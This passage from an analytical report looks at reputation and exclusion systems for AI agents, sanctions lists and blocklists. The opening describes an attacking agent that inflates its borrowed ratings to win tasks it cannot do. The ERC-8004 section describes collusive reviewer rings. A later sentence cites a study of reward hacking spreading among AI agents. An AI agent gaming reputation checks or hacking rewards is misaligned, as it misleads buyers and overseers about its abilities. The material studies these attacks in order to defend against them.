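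Xia and Wang added such an attacker to the published results of the 14 LLM agents described in the previous section. Routing regret, the gap in ability between the best available agent and the chosen one, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 because phone tasks went to an agent with no ability to do them. Limiting the amount of borrowed evidence didn't help, and neither did borrowing only between skills that were correlated in the data. Ability in notes and phone tasks was correlated among the honest agents, so the attacker's record in notes counted as evidence that it could do phone tasks.

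The attack stopped, and regret returned to 0, when agents couldn't borrow evidence for a skill they had never attempted. An attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needed 64 successes in notes to win phone tasks again. After two failures, even 64 successes weren't enough. The rule also means that an honest agent that is excellent at related work gets no credit for it until somebody gives it a first task in the new skill.

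The formula is part of the problem because it treats a tenth of a success as proof of perfect ability. Under the beta rule from the first section, the same borrowed success would give a score of (0.1 + 1)/(0.1 + 2), or 0.52, and the attacker would need 80 successes in notes to reach 0.9. Xia and Wang did not test such a rule. It would make limits on borrowed evidence effective again, though the attack would still be possible.

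### ERC-8004 in practice

ERC-8004 shows what happens when an open system records feedback and leaves these problems to its users. The standard defines three registries.

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer of the token also acquires the agent's record.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. Each record contains a number, two optional labels that say what the number measures, and an optional link to supporting evidence.
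- The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, for example by someone who runs a task again. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the main networks they studied.

The deployed reputation registry lets any account rate any agent without proof that the two have interacted, except that an agent's owner and authorized operators can't rate it. An owner can get around this by using another account. One draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, required an agent to authorize each client's feedback in advance. This would keep out strangers, but an agent could also refuse to authorize clients it expected to complain. The draft states that Sybil attacks would still be possible and that other developers are expected to build systems that rate the reviewers.

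By May 2026, few such safeguards were in use. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined, between 98.7% and 100% of feedback records came with no evidence of a payment or task. On each blockchain, one additional rating of 100 could raise the median agent's average above 90. The median cost was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and 0.3 cents on Base. Among agents on Base with identifiable income, the median agent had received 70 cents. A single extreme value could also reduce the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 records.

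Xiong and colleagues then looked for coordinated reviewers. A new account usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay its first fees, so they identified the account that first sent money to each reviewer. They traced these payments back to their sources, including across blockchains, and treated reviewers with the same source as one group. The figures below come from their June 2026 study, revised in October.

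| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The method can flag people who have nothing to do with each other. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one account, and any two of them who later review agents would appear to share a funder. The same could happen to users of a platform that gives newcomers a little money. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't describe a filter for exchanges or give a false-positive rate. Coordination also doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company might use many accounts to test whether agents are working.

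For the largest groups, the reviewers' behaviour supports the accusation of coordination. On BSC, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all feedback there, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. The finding that coordinated accounts wrote most of the feedback on BSC therefore doesn't depend on the method classifying every small group correctly.

The main method also misses some groups. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. The method would not have linked these accounts because their direct funder was a contract. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing the operator behind the contract. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

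Flagged feedback did not always raise scores. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged records lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9 points on BSC and hardly changed it on Base. The Ethereum results best fit the idea of a ring promoting its members. Flagged reviewers there had rated 81% of the rated agents that offered a service. Where a comparison was possible, their feedback had raised those agents' scores by a median of 16 points.

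On Base, the flagged reviewers seem to have rated almost every agent. They left feedback for 98.5% of the rated agents that had not linked to a description of themselves. Good ratings from a ring are therefore weak evidence that an agent belongs to it, because the agent may never have asked for them.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use medians, tie feedback to verified payments and cap the influence of reviewers who share a funder. The payments would need checking, because on Base the method flagged feedback that claimed a proof of payment just as often as feedback that didn't. A cap per funder would limit large rings, but it would also reduce the influence of honest reviewers who use the same exchange.

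There would have been little data for weighting ERC-8004 reviewers by their own reputations, as EigenTrust does. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that registered agents rarely rated one another and that about 95% had no clients on record. Agents may have dealt with one another without recording it, and Ethereum's high fees discourage feedback, so the data may understate how much agents trust one another.

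Even a perfect filter would leave most rated agents on BSC and Base without a score. The average rated agent had only about seven feedback records on BSC and four on Base, so removing one group's ratings often removes all of an agent's feedback. A strict gate would then exclude these agents, including any that had done good work, along with the newcomers.

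## How one exclusion leads to others

If a registry discards a ring's ratings, honest agents that the ring rated can fall below the gate too. One exclusion can lead to others in three ways. An agent can lose the support of an excluded voucher, it can inherit distrust from an excluded partner, or buyers can refuse it because enough other buyers already do. A chain of exclusions is an exclusion cascade when it goes further than the evidence on each agent justifies.

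### When a voucher loses its standing

An agent can lose its whole score when its only supporter does, as D did in the four-agent EigenTrust network. The effect usually fades with distance, because most agents have other supporters and each agent passes on only a fraction of its score. But a gate can turn a small loss of score into a complete loss.

PGP's rule for accepting keys is a gate of this kind. Suppose Ana's software accepts Gus's key because exactly three marginally trusted introducers signed it. If one introducer's key turns out to be false, only two of the signatures still count, and the software stops accepting Gus's key. If Ana fully trusts Gus as an introducer, the software also stops accepting any key that relied on his signature alone, even though nobody has reported anything about Gus or the people whose keys he signed.

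When an agent is excluded, the agents it vouched for are most at risk if they have few other supporters and scores just above the threshold, as many newcomers do. Losing a supporter removes a reason to trust an agent, leaving it in the position of a stranger, but isn't evidence of bad conduct. A buyer that sees only that the agent fell below the threshold can't tell it from a cheat.

### Is the enemy of an enemy a friend?

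Distrust does not pass along a chain as trust does. If A trusts B's judgment and B trusts C, A has some reason to trust C. If A distrusts B and B distrusts C, *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes two opposite conclusions A could draw. B's values may be so opposed to A's that anyone B distrusts is probably a good partner for A. Or B may be a poor judge, and if even B looks down on C, A should distrust C strongly.

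If trust counts as +1 and distrust as −1, multiplying the values along a chain makes the enemy of an enemy a friend. It can also give the absurd result that an agent distrusts itself. This happens when A trusts B, B trusts C and C distrusts A, because the product around the circle is −1.

Guha and colleagues also considered a more cautious rule, one-step distrust. A accepts warnings from agents it trusts but ignores all ratings by agents it distrusts, so if A distrusts B, it disregards B's opinion of C. Jøsang's formula for chains has a similar effect, because it turns distrust of an adviser into uncertainty about whoever the adviser describes.

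The researchers compared the rules on data from Epinions, a product review website. Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which led many to game the system. It later let users mark one another as trusted or distrusted, where before they could only mark trust. The data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 ratings, of which 85% expressed trust. The researchers hid one rating at a time and predicted it from the rest. They did this for 3,250 ratings under each of 81 combinations of settings. The table gives the error rates for the settings that produced the best result.

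| Treatment of distrust | Errors on all hidden ratings | Errors when half the hidden ratings were distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| One-step distrust | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Pass it along chains like trust | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| Always guess trust | 15% | 50% |

Passing distrust along chains was no better than ignoring it. With one combination of settings, passing it along got 36.5% of ratings wrong, more than twice the error rate of always guessing trust. One-step distrust did best in all nine comparisons that combined chains the same way as the table. Results were mixed with another method, which added up the evidence from chains of different lengths. These tests measured how well each rule predicted users' opinions of one another, not whether the distrusted users had done anything wrong.

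Language models have trouble with distrusted sources too. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 configurations of openly available models read games of Werewolf, in which a hidden team of wolves tries to mislead the villagers. The models rated their suspicion of players from −3 to 3, then reported how each accusation changed it. An accusation by a player they trusted raised their suspicion of the target by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf.

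When the models already distrusted the accuser, the increases were only 0.33 and 0.14. The largest models nearly disregarded such accusations, with suspicion rising by 0.10 after a villager's and falling by 0.12 after a wolf's. Because Werewolf has only two teams, an accusation by a known wolf is some evidence that the target is innocent. A cheat's accusation gives no such evidence in a market with many independent agents. Yang and colleagues did not test the leading closed models.

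In Seliuchenko's *TrustFlow*, flagging an AI agent as spam, harmful, low-quality or malicious lowers its reputation. The size of the deduction depends on the severity of the flag and the reporter's own reputation. Flags that come with a cryptographically signed response from the accused agent count six times as much as unverified ones.

Heavy flagging could push an agent's reputation below zero. Flags from that agent would then raise their targets' scores, because subtracting a negative number adds to the score, and its praise would lower them. *TrustFlow* prevents both by replacing negative reputations with zero, so the agent's ratings have no effect.

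In a simulation with 50 agents, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60% to 66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. This is encouraging, but flagging a highly ranked agent would be a harder test. The two malicious agents had ranked only 39th and 42nd in the attack tests, so other agents had little support from them to lose.

### Exclusion by association

An excluded agent's partners can come under suspicion even if they never vouched for it. The shunning rule spreads bad reputations from an agent to its partners, and sanctions law can give firms a legal reason to avoid a listed party's associates.

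Suppose each agent has five partners, and each partner of an excluded agent has a probability *r* of exclusion. The first exclusion causes 5*r* more on average. Each of these agents has four partners besides the one that brought it down, so it causes 4*r* more. Every later generation is, on average, 4*r* times the size of the one before. If 4*r* is less than 1, the generations shrink, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

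1 + 5*r*/(1 − 4*r*)

This gives about two agents when *r* is 0.1, six when *r* is 0.2 and 31 when *r* is 0.24. If 4*r* exceeds 1, each generation of exclusions tends to be larger than the last. When *r* is 0.3, the chain still dies out early 53% of the time, because the first few partners may all avoid exclusion. Otherwise, in a large network with random links, it reaches about 47% of all agents. A modest increase in how harshly buyers treat associates can therefore spread exclusion from a few agents to much of the network.

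The calculation assumes the network is tree-like, meaning that an agent's partners rarely deal with one another. In a close-knit group, many links lead back to agents already excluded, which limits the spread. But an agent with several excluded partners also faces several chances of exclusion. The calculation also assumes that *r* is the same for every partner and at every distance, that the chances are independent, and that nobody intervenes or readmits an agent.

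Uneven numbers of partners make a large difference. The sociologist Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, derived a general condition for spread. If *r* is the same for everyone and *k* is an agent's number of partners, the condition becomes

*r* × (average of *k*(*k* − 1)) / (average of *k*) > 1

Suppose that 90% of agents have three partners and 10% have 23, so the average is still five. The well-connected agents hold 46% of all links, so exclusion soon reaches one of them and exposes 22 more partners. The quantity that governs further spread rises from 4*r* to 11.2*r*. At *r* = 0.2 it is 2.24, so an exclusion that would have stopped at about six agents can now spread widely. The Epinions network was also very uneven, with a few users giving or receiving a large share of the ratings.

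Whether the spread of exclusion is justified depends on how often attackers deal with accomplices rather than victims. Suppose that 20% of an attacker's partners are also attackers, compared with 5% of an honest agent's partners. A partner of an exposed attacker then has an 80% chance of being honest. A buyer that requires a 90% chance is right to refuse that partner, even though four in five of the agents it refuses for this reason are honest.

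The evidence against agents one step further away is weaker. Another agent that deals with the excluded partner is an attacker with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 and honest with probability 0.92, so the buyer should accept it. A buyer that refuses it anyway is treating the excluded partner as a proven attacker.

### Refusal by numbers

A buyer may also refuse a supplier simply because other buyers do. Refusal then spreads from buyer to buyer until the supplier has no customers left. In Watts's general model of such processes, each agent watches a set of neighbours and switches from one choice to another once the share of them that have switched reaches the agent's threshold.

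Suppose every buyer's threshold is 18%. A buyer that watches five others stops dealing with the supplier as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20%, but a buyer that watches six waits for a second refusal. While refusals are rare, hardly any buyer sees two, so refusals can spread only through buyers that need to see just one. A few early refusals spread widely if enough of these buyers are connected to one another. Once they have all refused, the buyers that need to see more than one refusal see several and refuse too.

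The condition for this is the same as above, except that *r* becomes the probability that one refusal is enough to tip an agent with *k* neighbours. With random links and a threshold of 18%, the quantity that must exceed 1 is 1.7 when buyers watch four others on average and 0.3 when they watch eight. Wide cascades are possible only when the average is between about one and six, because below that range the network is split into separate pieces, and above it one refusal is too small a share of what most buyers see to tip them.

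Near the upper end of the range, cascades are very rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials on a network of 1,000 agents, Watts saw a single large cascade, which reached essentially the whole network. The event that triggered it looked no different from those in the other trials. An operator who had watched hundreds of refusals fail to spread could wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

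Wide cascades are more likely when agents have different thresholds, because the easily tipped agents can still be well connected. They are less likely when some agents have many more neighbours than others, because a well-connected agent is hard to tip if the rule depends on the share of its neighbours that have refused. This is the opposite of the result for association with a constant *r*. However, more agents see a well-connected agent refuse, so within the range where cascades are possible, a cascade that starts with one has a better chance of spreading.

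A public count lets every buyer see how many others have refused a supplier. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the outcome can then depend on small differences between individuals. Suppose one of 100 buyers refuses a supplier after a bad dealing. A second refuses once it sees one refusal, a third once it sees two, and so on, until all 100 have refused. If the second buyer had needed to see two refusals, the process would have stopped after the first, even though the evidence about the supplier was the same.

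### Blocked servers in the fediverse

Rules that count refusals already operate in the fediverse, a set of linked, independently run social networks. Its servers exchange posts, and a server's administrators can block another server entirely (defederation). Many administrators use shared blocklists. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines these lists on servers that run Mastodon, popular fediverse software. One list, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server only if it appears on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists. Another, CARIAD, requires agreement among 51% of its sources, and a directory called The Bad Space requires reports from at least two communities.

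Such rules guard against one administrator's mistake, but only if the sources decide independently. Seirdy Tier-0 does not name its 27 sources, so outsiders can't check whether some copy others. Tools such as FediBlockHole can import blocklists from other servers automatically. Of the 1,807 servers that Zhang and colleagues examined, 364 published their blocklists, and only 169 of these gave reasons. People review the entries on several of the shared lists, which can interrupt a chain of copying.

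Large numbers of reports or blocks can also come from a coordinated campaign. One moderator described how right-wing users report queer people's accounts in large numbers to get them banned, and worried that something similar could happen with blocklists. Large servers are partly protected by their size. Two moderators wanted to block mastodon.social over what they saw as poor moderation, but this would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. Small servers lack this protection, so the branching calculation's assumption of an equal chance of exclusion is unrealistic here.

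Blocking between servers is common. *Polarization in Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2023) collected more than 135,000 such blocks. That total can't show how many blocks led to others, since thousands of administrators might independently block the same source of spam.

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, measured how 214 defederations affected accounts that had exchanged replies across the broken links. They compared each of 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers with a similar account that no defederation had affected. In their model, a typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts per week just before the block to 19.6 just after, while its match made 22.8 posts per week after the block. Accounts on the blocking servers showed no measurable effect, and toxicity did not measurably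 change on either side.

These results are relevant to exclusion by association because a block affects every account on a server, whatever each has done. They also suggest that blocking does little harm to the blocking server's own users, so administrators have little reason to hold back. But they do not show a cascade. Colglazier and colleagues left out accounts that experienced blocks on more than one day, to keep the effects of different blocks separate. A study of cascades would need those cases, along with the date of each block, what the administrators knew at the time, and separate evidence of how the blocked server behaved.

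### Evidence on AI agents

No one appears to have published a measurement of an exclusion cascade among AI agents. In the RepuNet experiments, Ren and colleagues saw cooperative agents form clusters and cut off agents that exploited others. An agent could also drop a partner after hearing gossip about it. But the isolated agents they describe had behaved badly themselves, so the experiments do not show whether their honest partners suffered too.

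The closest work is a simulation by three researchers at Ericsson, a telecoms equipment maker. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) models 15 AI agents that use 30 software tools from three vendors to manage phone networks. Each tool has a trust score from 0 to 100. When a tool misbehaves and loses points, tools that depend on it lose half as many, tools that depend on those lose a quarter as many, and the deductions stop after three steps. A tool that loses points this way does not set off a new chain, so the design rules out a runaway cascade.

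Even when Sharma and colleagues passed on only 10% to 30% of the penalty at each step, about 37% of the tools demoted because of a dependency had not misbehaved. These tools had scores close to a threshold, so a small deduction pushed them below it.

Experiments with live agents are feasible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes networks of 256 AI agents with one planted cheater, designed to study how cheating spreads. A similar experiment could plant one false flag and count how many of the flagged agent's honest partners are then refused by other agents.

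### The case for fast exclusion

An attacker that deals with many agents can do a lot of harm while each waits for its own evidence. In the Ericsson simulation, a faulty tool affected 7.7 services on average when operators noticed it only through the resulting faults, which took about three hours. With immediate warnings between vendors and deductions for dependent tools, the average fell to 3.0. The delays were assumptions of the model, so the figures illustrate the value of speed but do not measure it in a real network.

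Most of that benefit came from the warnings. When vendors warned one another directly but did not penalize dependent tools, the number of services a faulty tool affected fell to 3.2, a drop equal to about 95% of the full improvement. A network can therefore isolate an attacker quickly without excluding everyone connected to the attacker.

The evidence is stronger for penalizing agents that vouch for cheats. In file-sharing simulations by Donato and colleagues, combining this penalty with the spread of negative ratings prevented most of the bad downloads that spies had caused under EigenTrust. The spies were penalized for their own false ratings. An agent that only bought something from an attacker may be one of its victims.

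## Sanctions lists and liability for association

Governments that impose sanctions also have to decide how to treat a wrongdoer's associates. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list, known as the SDN list, of people, companies and other targets that Americans may not deal with. US banks must refuse to do business with anyone on the list and must freeze any listed party's property that they hold.

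A listing is a yes-or-no verdict that other parties have to enforce. A bank must refuse a listed customer even if the customer has repaid every loan for 20 years and the bank has not seen the evidence for the listing. The law also extends the effects of a listing to some unlisted associates, and cautious firms extend them to others.

### Companies that a listed party owns

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, as the law firm Davis Polk describes it, a company counts as blocked if listed parties own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds up the stakes of all listed owners, so two owners with 25% each are enough. It doesn't have to name the company or find any wrongdoing by it.

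An indirect stake counts if it is held through blocked companies. In the table, X and Y are listed parties, and owners not shown are unlisted.

| Company | Owner | Listed parties' share if stakes are multiplied | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X owns 50% | 50% | yes |
| B | A owns 50% | 25% | yes |
| C | B owns 50% | 12.5% | yes |
| D | X owns 49% | 49% | no |
| E | D owns 100% | 49% | no |
| F | X and Y own 25% each | 50% | yes |

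The 50 Percent Rule blocks Company C, although X owns only an eighth of it, but does not block D or E, although X owns almost half of each. The rule counts a blocked company's entire stake in the next company, however little of the blocked company X owns, so the effect does not weaken with distance. GnuPG's rule for accepting keys also ignores distance but, unlike the 50 Percent Rule, stops after five steps.

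The threshold also gives X a reason to sell. If X could cut its stake in A to 49%, all three companies in the chain would no longer be blocked. Some transfers exist only on paper. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes an oligarch who put his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. It tells firms to look for warning signs, such as a transfer to a relative or one made close to the date of a listing, and to judge the circumstances as a whole.

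Davis Polk objects that this blurs a rule that was useful because it was clear. Many of the signs have innocent explanations, since wealthy people often put property in trust for relatives, and the guidance gives no examples of how a firm could show that a suspicious transfer is legitimate. A fixed threshold is easy to get around, but replacing it with a vague one gives cautious banks a reason to refuse companies like D as well.

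The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that exporters may supply only with a licence. In September 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies that listed parties own by at least 50%. The bureau suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027.

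DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. The status of these subsidiaries has therefore changed twice, and may change again, without any new finding about what each did.

### Firms that deal with a listed party

Secondary sanctions put pressure on foreigners outside the sanctioning government's jurisdiction, whom ordinary sanctions do not bind. The United States can list a foreign company for dealing with a listed party, or stop a foreign bank from holding accounts at American banks. An executive order of December 2023 allowed OFAC to do either to foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Such a bank may have broken no law in its own country, but few international banks can operate without access to dollars.

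A company listed for its dealings can expose its own partners to the same risk, so secondary sanctions could in principle satisfy the branching condition from the previous section. The 50 Percent Rule applies automatically, but OFAC has to decide on each new secondary listing, which slows the spread. Even so, a firm that fears being listed next may end its dealings before OFAC acts.

### Why banks refuse more than the law requires

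A bank has more to lose from missing a sanctions match than from wrongly turning away a customer, who usually has little claim against it. According to TRM Labs, a company that screens cryptocurrency addresses, OFAC can generally impose civil penalties even on a firm that neither knew nor had reason to know it was breaking sanctions. In 2025, OFAC fined the venture capital firm GVA Capital about $216 million for knowingly managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment. The case shows how large a penalty can be, though not how much a firm would be fined for an honest mistake.

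A hypothetical bank earns $500 a year from each of 1,000 customers who send money to a high-risk country. One of them secretly acts for a listed party, and missing this would cost the bank $1 million. By the formula in the first section, the bank should keep a customer only if it is more than 99.95% sure that the customer is clean, but without further checks it is only 99.9% sure of each. Keeping them all would earn about $500,000 and cost $1 million, so the bank does better by dropping them all.

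If losing an account costs each honest customer $2,000, the 999 honest customers together lose about $2 million, which the bank leaves out of its calculation. Dropping everyone could still be right if the hidden customer were financing something terrible, but the bank would also drop everyone if the harm were small and the penalty large.

Investigating each customer might identify the guilty one. But if an investigation costs $600, the bank loses money on every customer it clears, so it will drop people it could have shown to be innocent. Bankers call it de-risking when they drop whole classes of customers, such as charities working in war zones or banks in a particular country.

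### The decline of correspondent banking

De-risking can do the most damage when the customer is a bank. A correspondent bank makes and receives payments for a bank in another country, and that bank may have no other way to move dollars. If the correspondent ends the relationship, the loss can affect all of the foreign bank's customers.

ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018) reports that the number of active correspondent banking relationships fell by 15.5% from 2011 to the end of 2017. Its figures come from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. CPMI's *New correspondent banking data*, a commentary by an international committee on payments, reports a further fall of about 3.5% in 2018. The Payments Association, an industry group, cites official figures showing a total decline of 25% by 2020. The decline has since slowed, according to the trade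 publication Trade Treasury Payments.

In 2020, the number of correspondent banking relationships fell by 4% while the value of cross-border payments rose by 2% and their volume by 7%, so weak demand doesn't seem to be the reason for the decline. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a study of payment messages from 2011 to 2018, describes correspondents as less willing to take on new banks and selectively leaving the business.

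It is much harder to say how far sanctions caused this decline. Rules against money laundering also require expensive checks and carry large penalties, and a small foreign bank may bring in too little business to cover these costs. Mergers between banks reduce the number of relationships too. Relationships for dollar payments fell by 23% from 2011 to 2017, more than the average. Either American sanctions or American penalties for money laundering could explain the larger fall, but euro relationships also declined faster than average.

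Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* reports that correspondent banking fell in every region, most sharply in Latin America, where US sanctions target only a few countries. Sanctions probably contributed to the decline, but these figures don't show how much, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole 25% to them.

### Tornado Cash and the unwanted payments

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. Users pay ether, Ethereum's currency, into a common pool and later withdraw it to a different address, which makes it hard to link the withdrawal to the deposit. OFAC listed the service on 8 August 2022, saying it had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

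Anyone who withdrew money could send it to any address, and the recipient could not refuse it. Within days, somebody sent small sums to more than 600 addresses. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* reports that the recipients included Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the television host Jimmy Fallon. Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, could then no longer use the website of Aave, a lending service. The websites of the trading services Uniswap and Balancer reportedly blocked users as well.

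Aave's website used data from TRM Labs, which can tell a customer three things about an address:

- whether it is itself on a sanctions list or belongs to someone who is;
- whether it has dealt directly with a sanctioned address;
- whether money has passed between it and a sanctioned address through intermediaries.

Each customer decides which of these should lead to a block. According to TRM Labs, blocking every address that had dealt with a sanctioned one had not caused problems before Tornado Cash. Such dealings were normally deliberate, so they were reasonable evidence against both sides. With Tornado Cash, a stranger could create that evidence by sending funds to someone's address.

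Aave said that the data was accurate but that its own website had applied it wrongly, and at least one blocked user soon regained access. In *Address Blocking and TRM Labs*, a post on Aave's forum, a member complained that nobody had consulted the project's members about blocking addresses or using TRM Labs. The blocks applied only to the websites, so a blocked user could still reach Aave's underlying programs through another website.

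The law gave the websites some reason for caution. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, OFAC later explained that its prohibitions technically covered unsolicited payments, but said it would not prioritize punishing recipients for late reports. TRM Labs let customers ignore dealings from before the listing and set a minimum amount that would count.

*Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a rule without such a minimum could reach. In the first 48 hours, 12 ether from sanctioned services went to addresses that controlled at least 9 million ether. By March 2025, about 67.9 million addresses held money that could have come from Tornado Cash, though in 99% of them it made up less than 5% of the balance.

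A threshold of 5% would therefore reduce the number of blocked addresses from 67.9 million to about 623,000. However, the addresses no longer blocked held 76% of the traceable money. Liu and colleagues used 5% only as a starting point for their analysis and note that judging any threshold properly would require knowing which addresses are guilty.

A percentage threshold also protects large holders better than small ones. An attacker has to send about 0.53 ether to push an address holding 10 ether over the 5% line, but only about 0.005 ether to do the same to an address holding 0.1. Most of the well-known victims of August 2022 would have been safe under this rule, but an attacker could still exclude thousands of small users cheaply.

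The listing reduced the use of Tornado Cash. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that transaction volume dropped by about 72%. Yet Liu and colleagues found that attackers used the service in 78% of 60 security incidents on Ethereum while it was under sanctions. The threat of a sanctions penalty deters someone who has just stolen millions less than it deters an ordinary user who wants privacy.

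### How a party gets off a list

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022. They lost in the district court but won on appeal in November 2024. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the law let OFAC block property. The appeals court held that programs nobody can alter or remove are not property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them.

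In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice told the district court that the Treasury had delisted Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025 and that the case was now moot. The users wanted a guarantee against a new listing, and the judge gave them one, according to DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions*. The sanctions had lasted 957 days. They ended because of the meaning of "property", and the appeals court did not find that OFAC was wrong about the laundering.

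A listed party can also ask OFAC to remove it by arguing that the facts were wrong or have changed. The Entity List has a similar procedure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that an application takes 15 hours to prepare. A company blocked only because of its owner, like C in the table, has no entry of its own to contest, so it has to wait until its ownership changes or its owner is removed from the list.

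A party needs to know the case against it to contest a listing. The most important rulings on this concern Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States listed as a supporter of terrorism on 12 October 2001. A United Nations committee added him to its own list five days later, and the European Union copied that entry and froze his assets two days after that. Nobody had told Kadi what the evidence against him was. The EU had not examined it independently, so although he was now on three lists, the third added nothing to the case against him.

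In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to have a court review his case and to keep his property. It gave the EU up to three months to fix this before the freeze lapsed. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in 2013. The Court of Justice held that when a listed person disputed the reasons, the authorities had to provide evidence for at least one that was sufficient to justify the listing, and that the person did not have to prove the reasons wrong. Most of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence for them.

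The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in 2012, after a review by an ombudsperson. It had created this independent post in 2009, as his case and others like it drew criticism. The United States removed him in 2014, 13 years after listing him. A government may have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, such as protecting an informant, and the 2013 ruling allows for this by letting judges see material that the listed person does not. But a person who receives no reasons can't point out even a simple mistake, such as a confusion of names.

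### The case for lists, and what carries over to agents

A shared list that every bank must follow keeps careful banks from losing business to careless ones. If each bank decides for itself, a money launderer whom one bank refuses can go to the next. Lists can also work fast. Brownworth and colleagues found that use of Tornado Cash fell immediately after it was listed, with no sign that users had anticipated the listing.

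A clear rule can protect associates. Under the 50 Percent Rule as firms long understood it, a bank could deal with company D without estimating how much influence X had over D. Each move away from a fixed threshold makes evasion harder but puts more companies like D at risk.

Much of this could happen among software agents without any government. An operator can give its agents a list to check before they deal with anyone, and the agents can refuse a listed partner within milliseconds. TRM Labs notes that large exchanges typically have staff who review alerts before acting, whereas websites like Aave's often run with little human involvement. Agents that apply a list automatically would likewise refuse partners with little human involvement.

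They would also be open to the same attack. Anyone can rate an agent in the ERC-8004 registries, so if a gate refused every agent that a collusive ring had praised, the ring could exclude any agent by praising it. Association is better evidence when the accused agent had to agree to it.

Private companies can also supply the lists. Cambridge Judge Business School describes Privacy Pools, a newer service similar to Tornado Cash, in which users who withdraw money must prove it came from deposits screened by outside firms. Users have to trust those firms to be accurate and not to censor legitimate activity. Operators would face the same one-sided incentive if they had to pay for the bad agents they admitted but not for the good ones they refused.

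Other features depend on state power. A private registry can't freeze a company's property or fine those who ignore its list. Even when the US government listed Tornado Cash, Brownworth and colleagues found that compliance weakened along the chain of parties that process an Ethereum transaction. Users responded most strongly, followed by the firms that assemble transactions into blocks, and then the operators who choose which blocks to add. Some large block-assembling firms began excluding Tornado Cash transactions only after a court upheld the listing in August 2023. Those who kept including them did not do so for money, since their blocks paid lower fees.

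The ownership rule also depends on the state for company records that tie each business to its owners. An agent's operator can often abandon a listed identity and register a new one, unless the registry checks who is behind it. States provide courts too, and Kadi and the Tornado Cash users could use them to make a government justify its list. An agent on a private list may have no such right unless the network's rules provide for appeals.

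## How a mistaken bad record spreads

A detector that classifies almost every agent correctly can still flag mostly innocent agents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are bad, and a detector flags 95% of the bad agents and 2% of the good ones. It flags 95 bad agents and 198 good ones, so 68% of the flagged agents are innocent. Good agents outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the bad agents do. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were bad, the same detector would flag 950 bad agents and 180 good ones, and only 16% of the flagged agents would be innocent.

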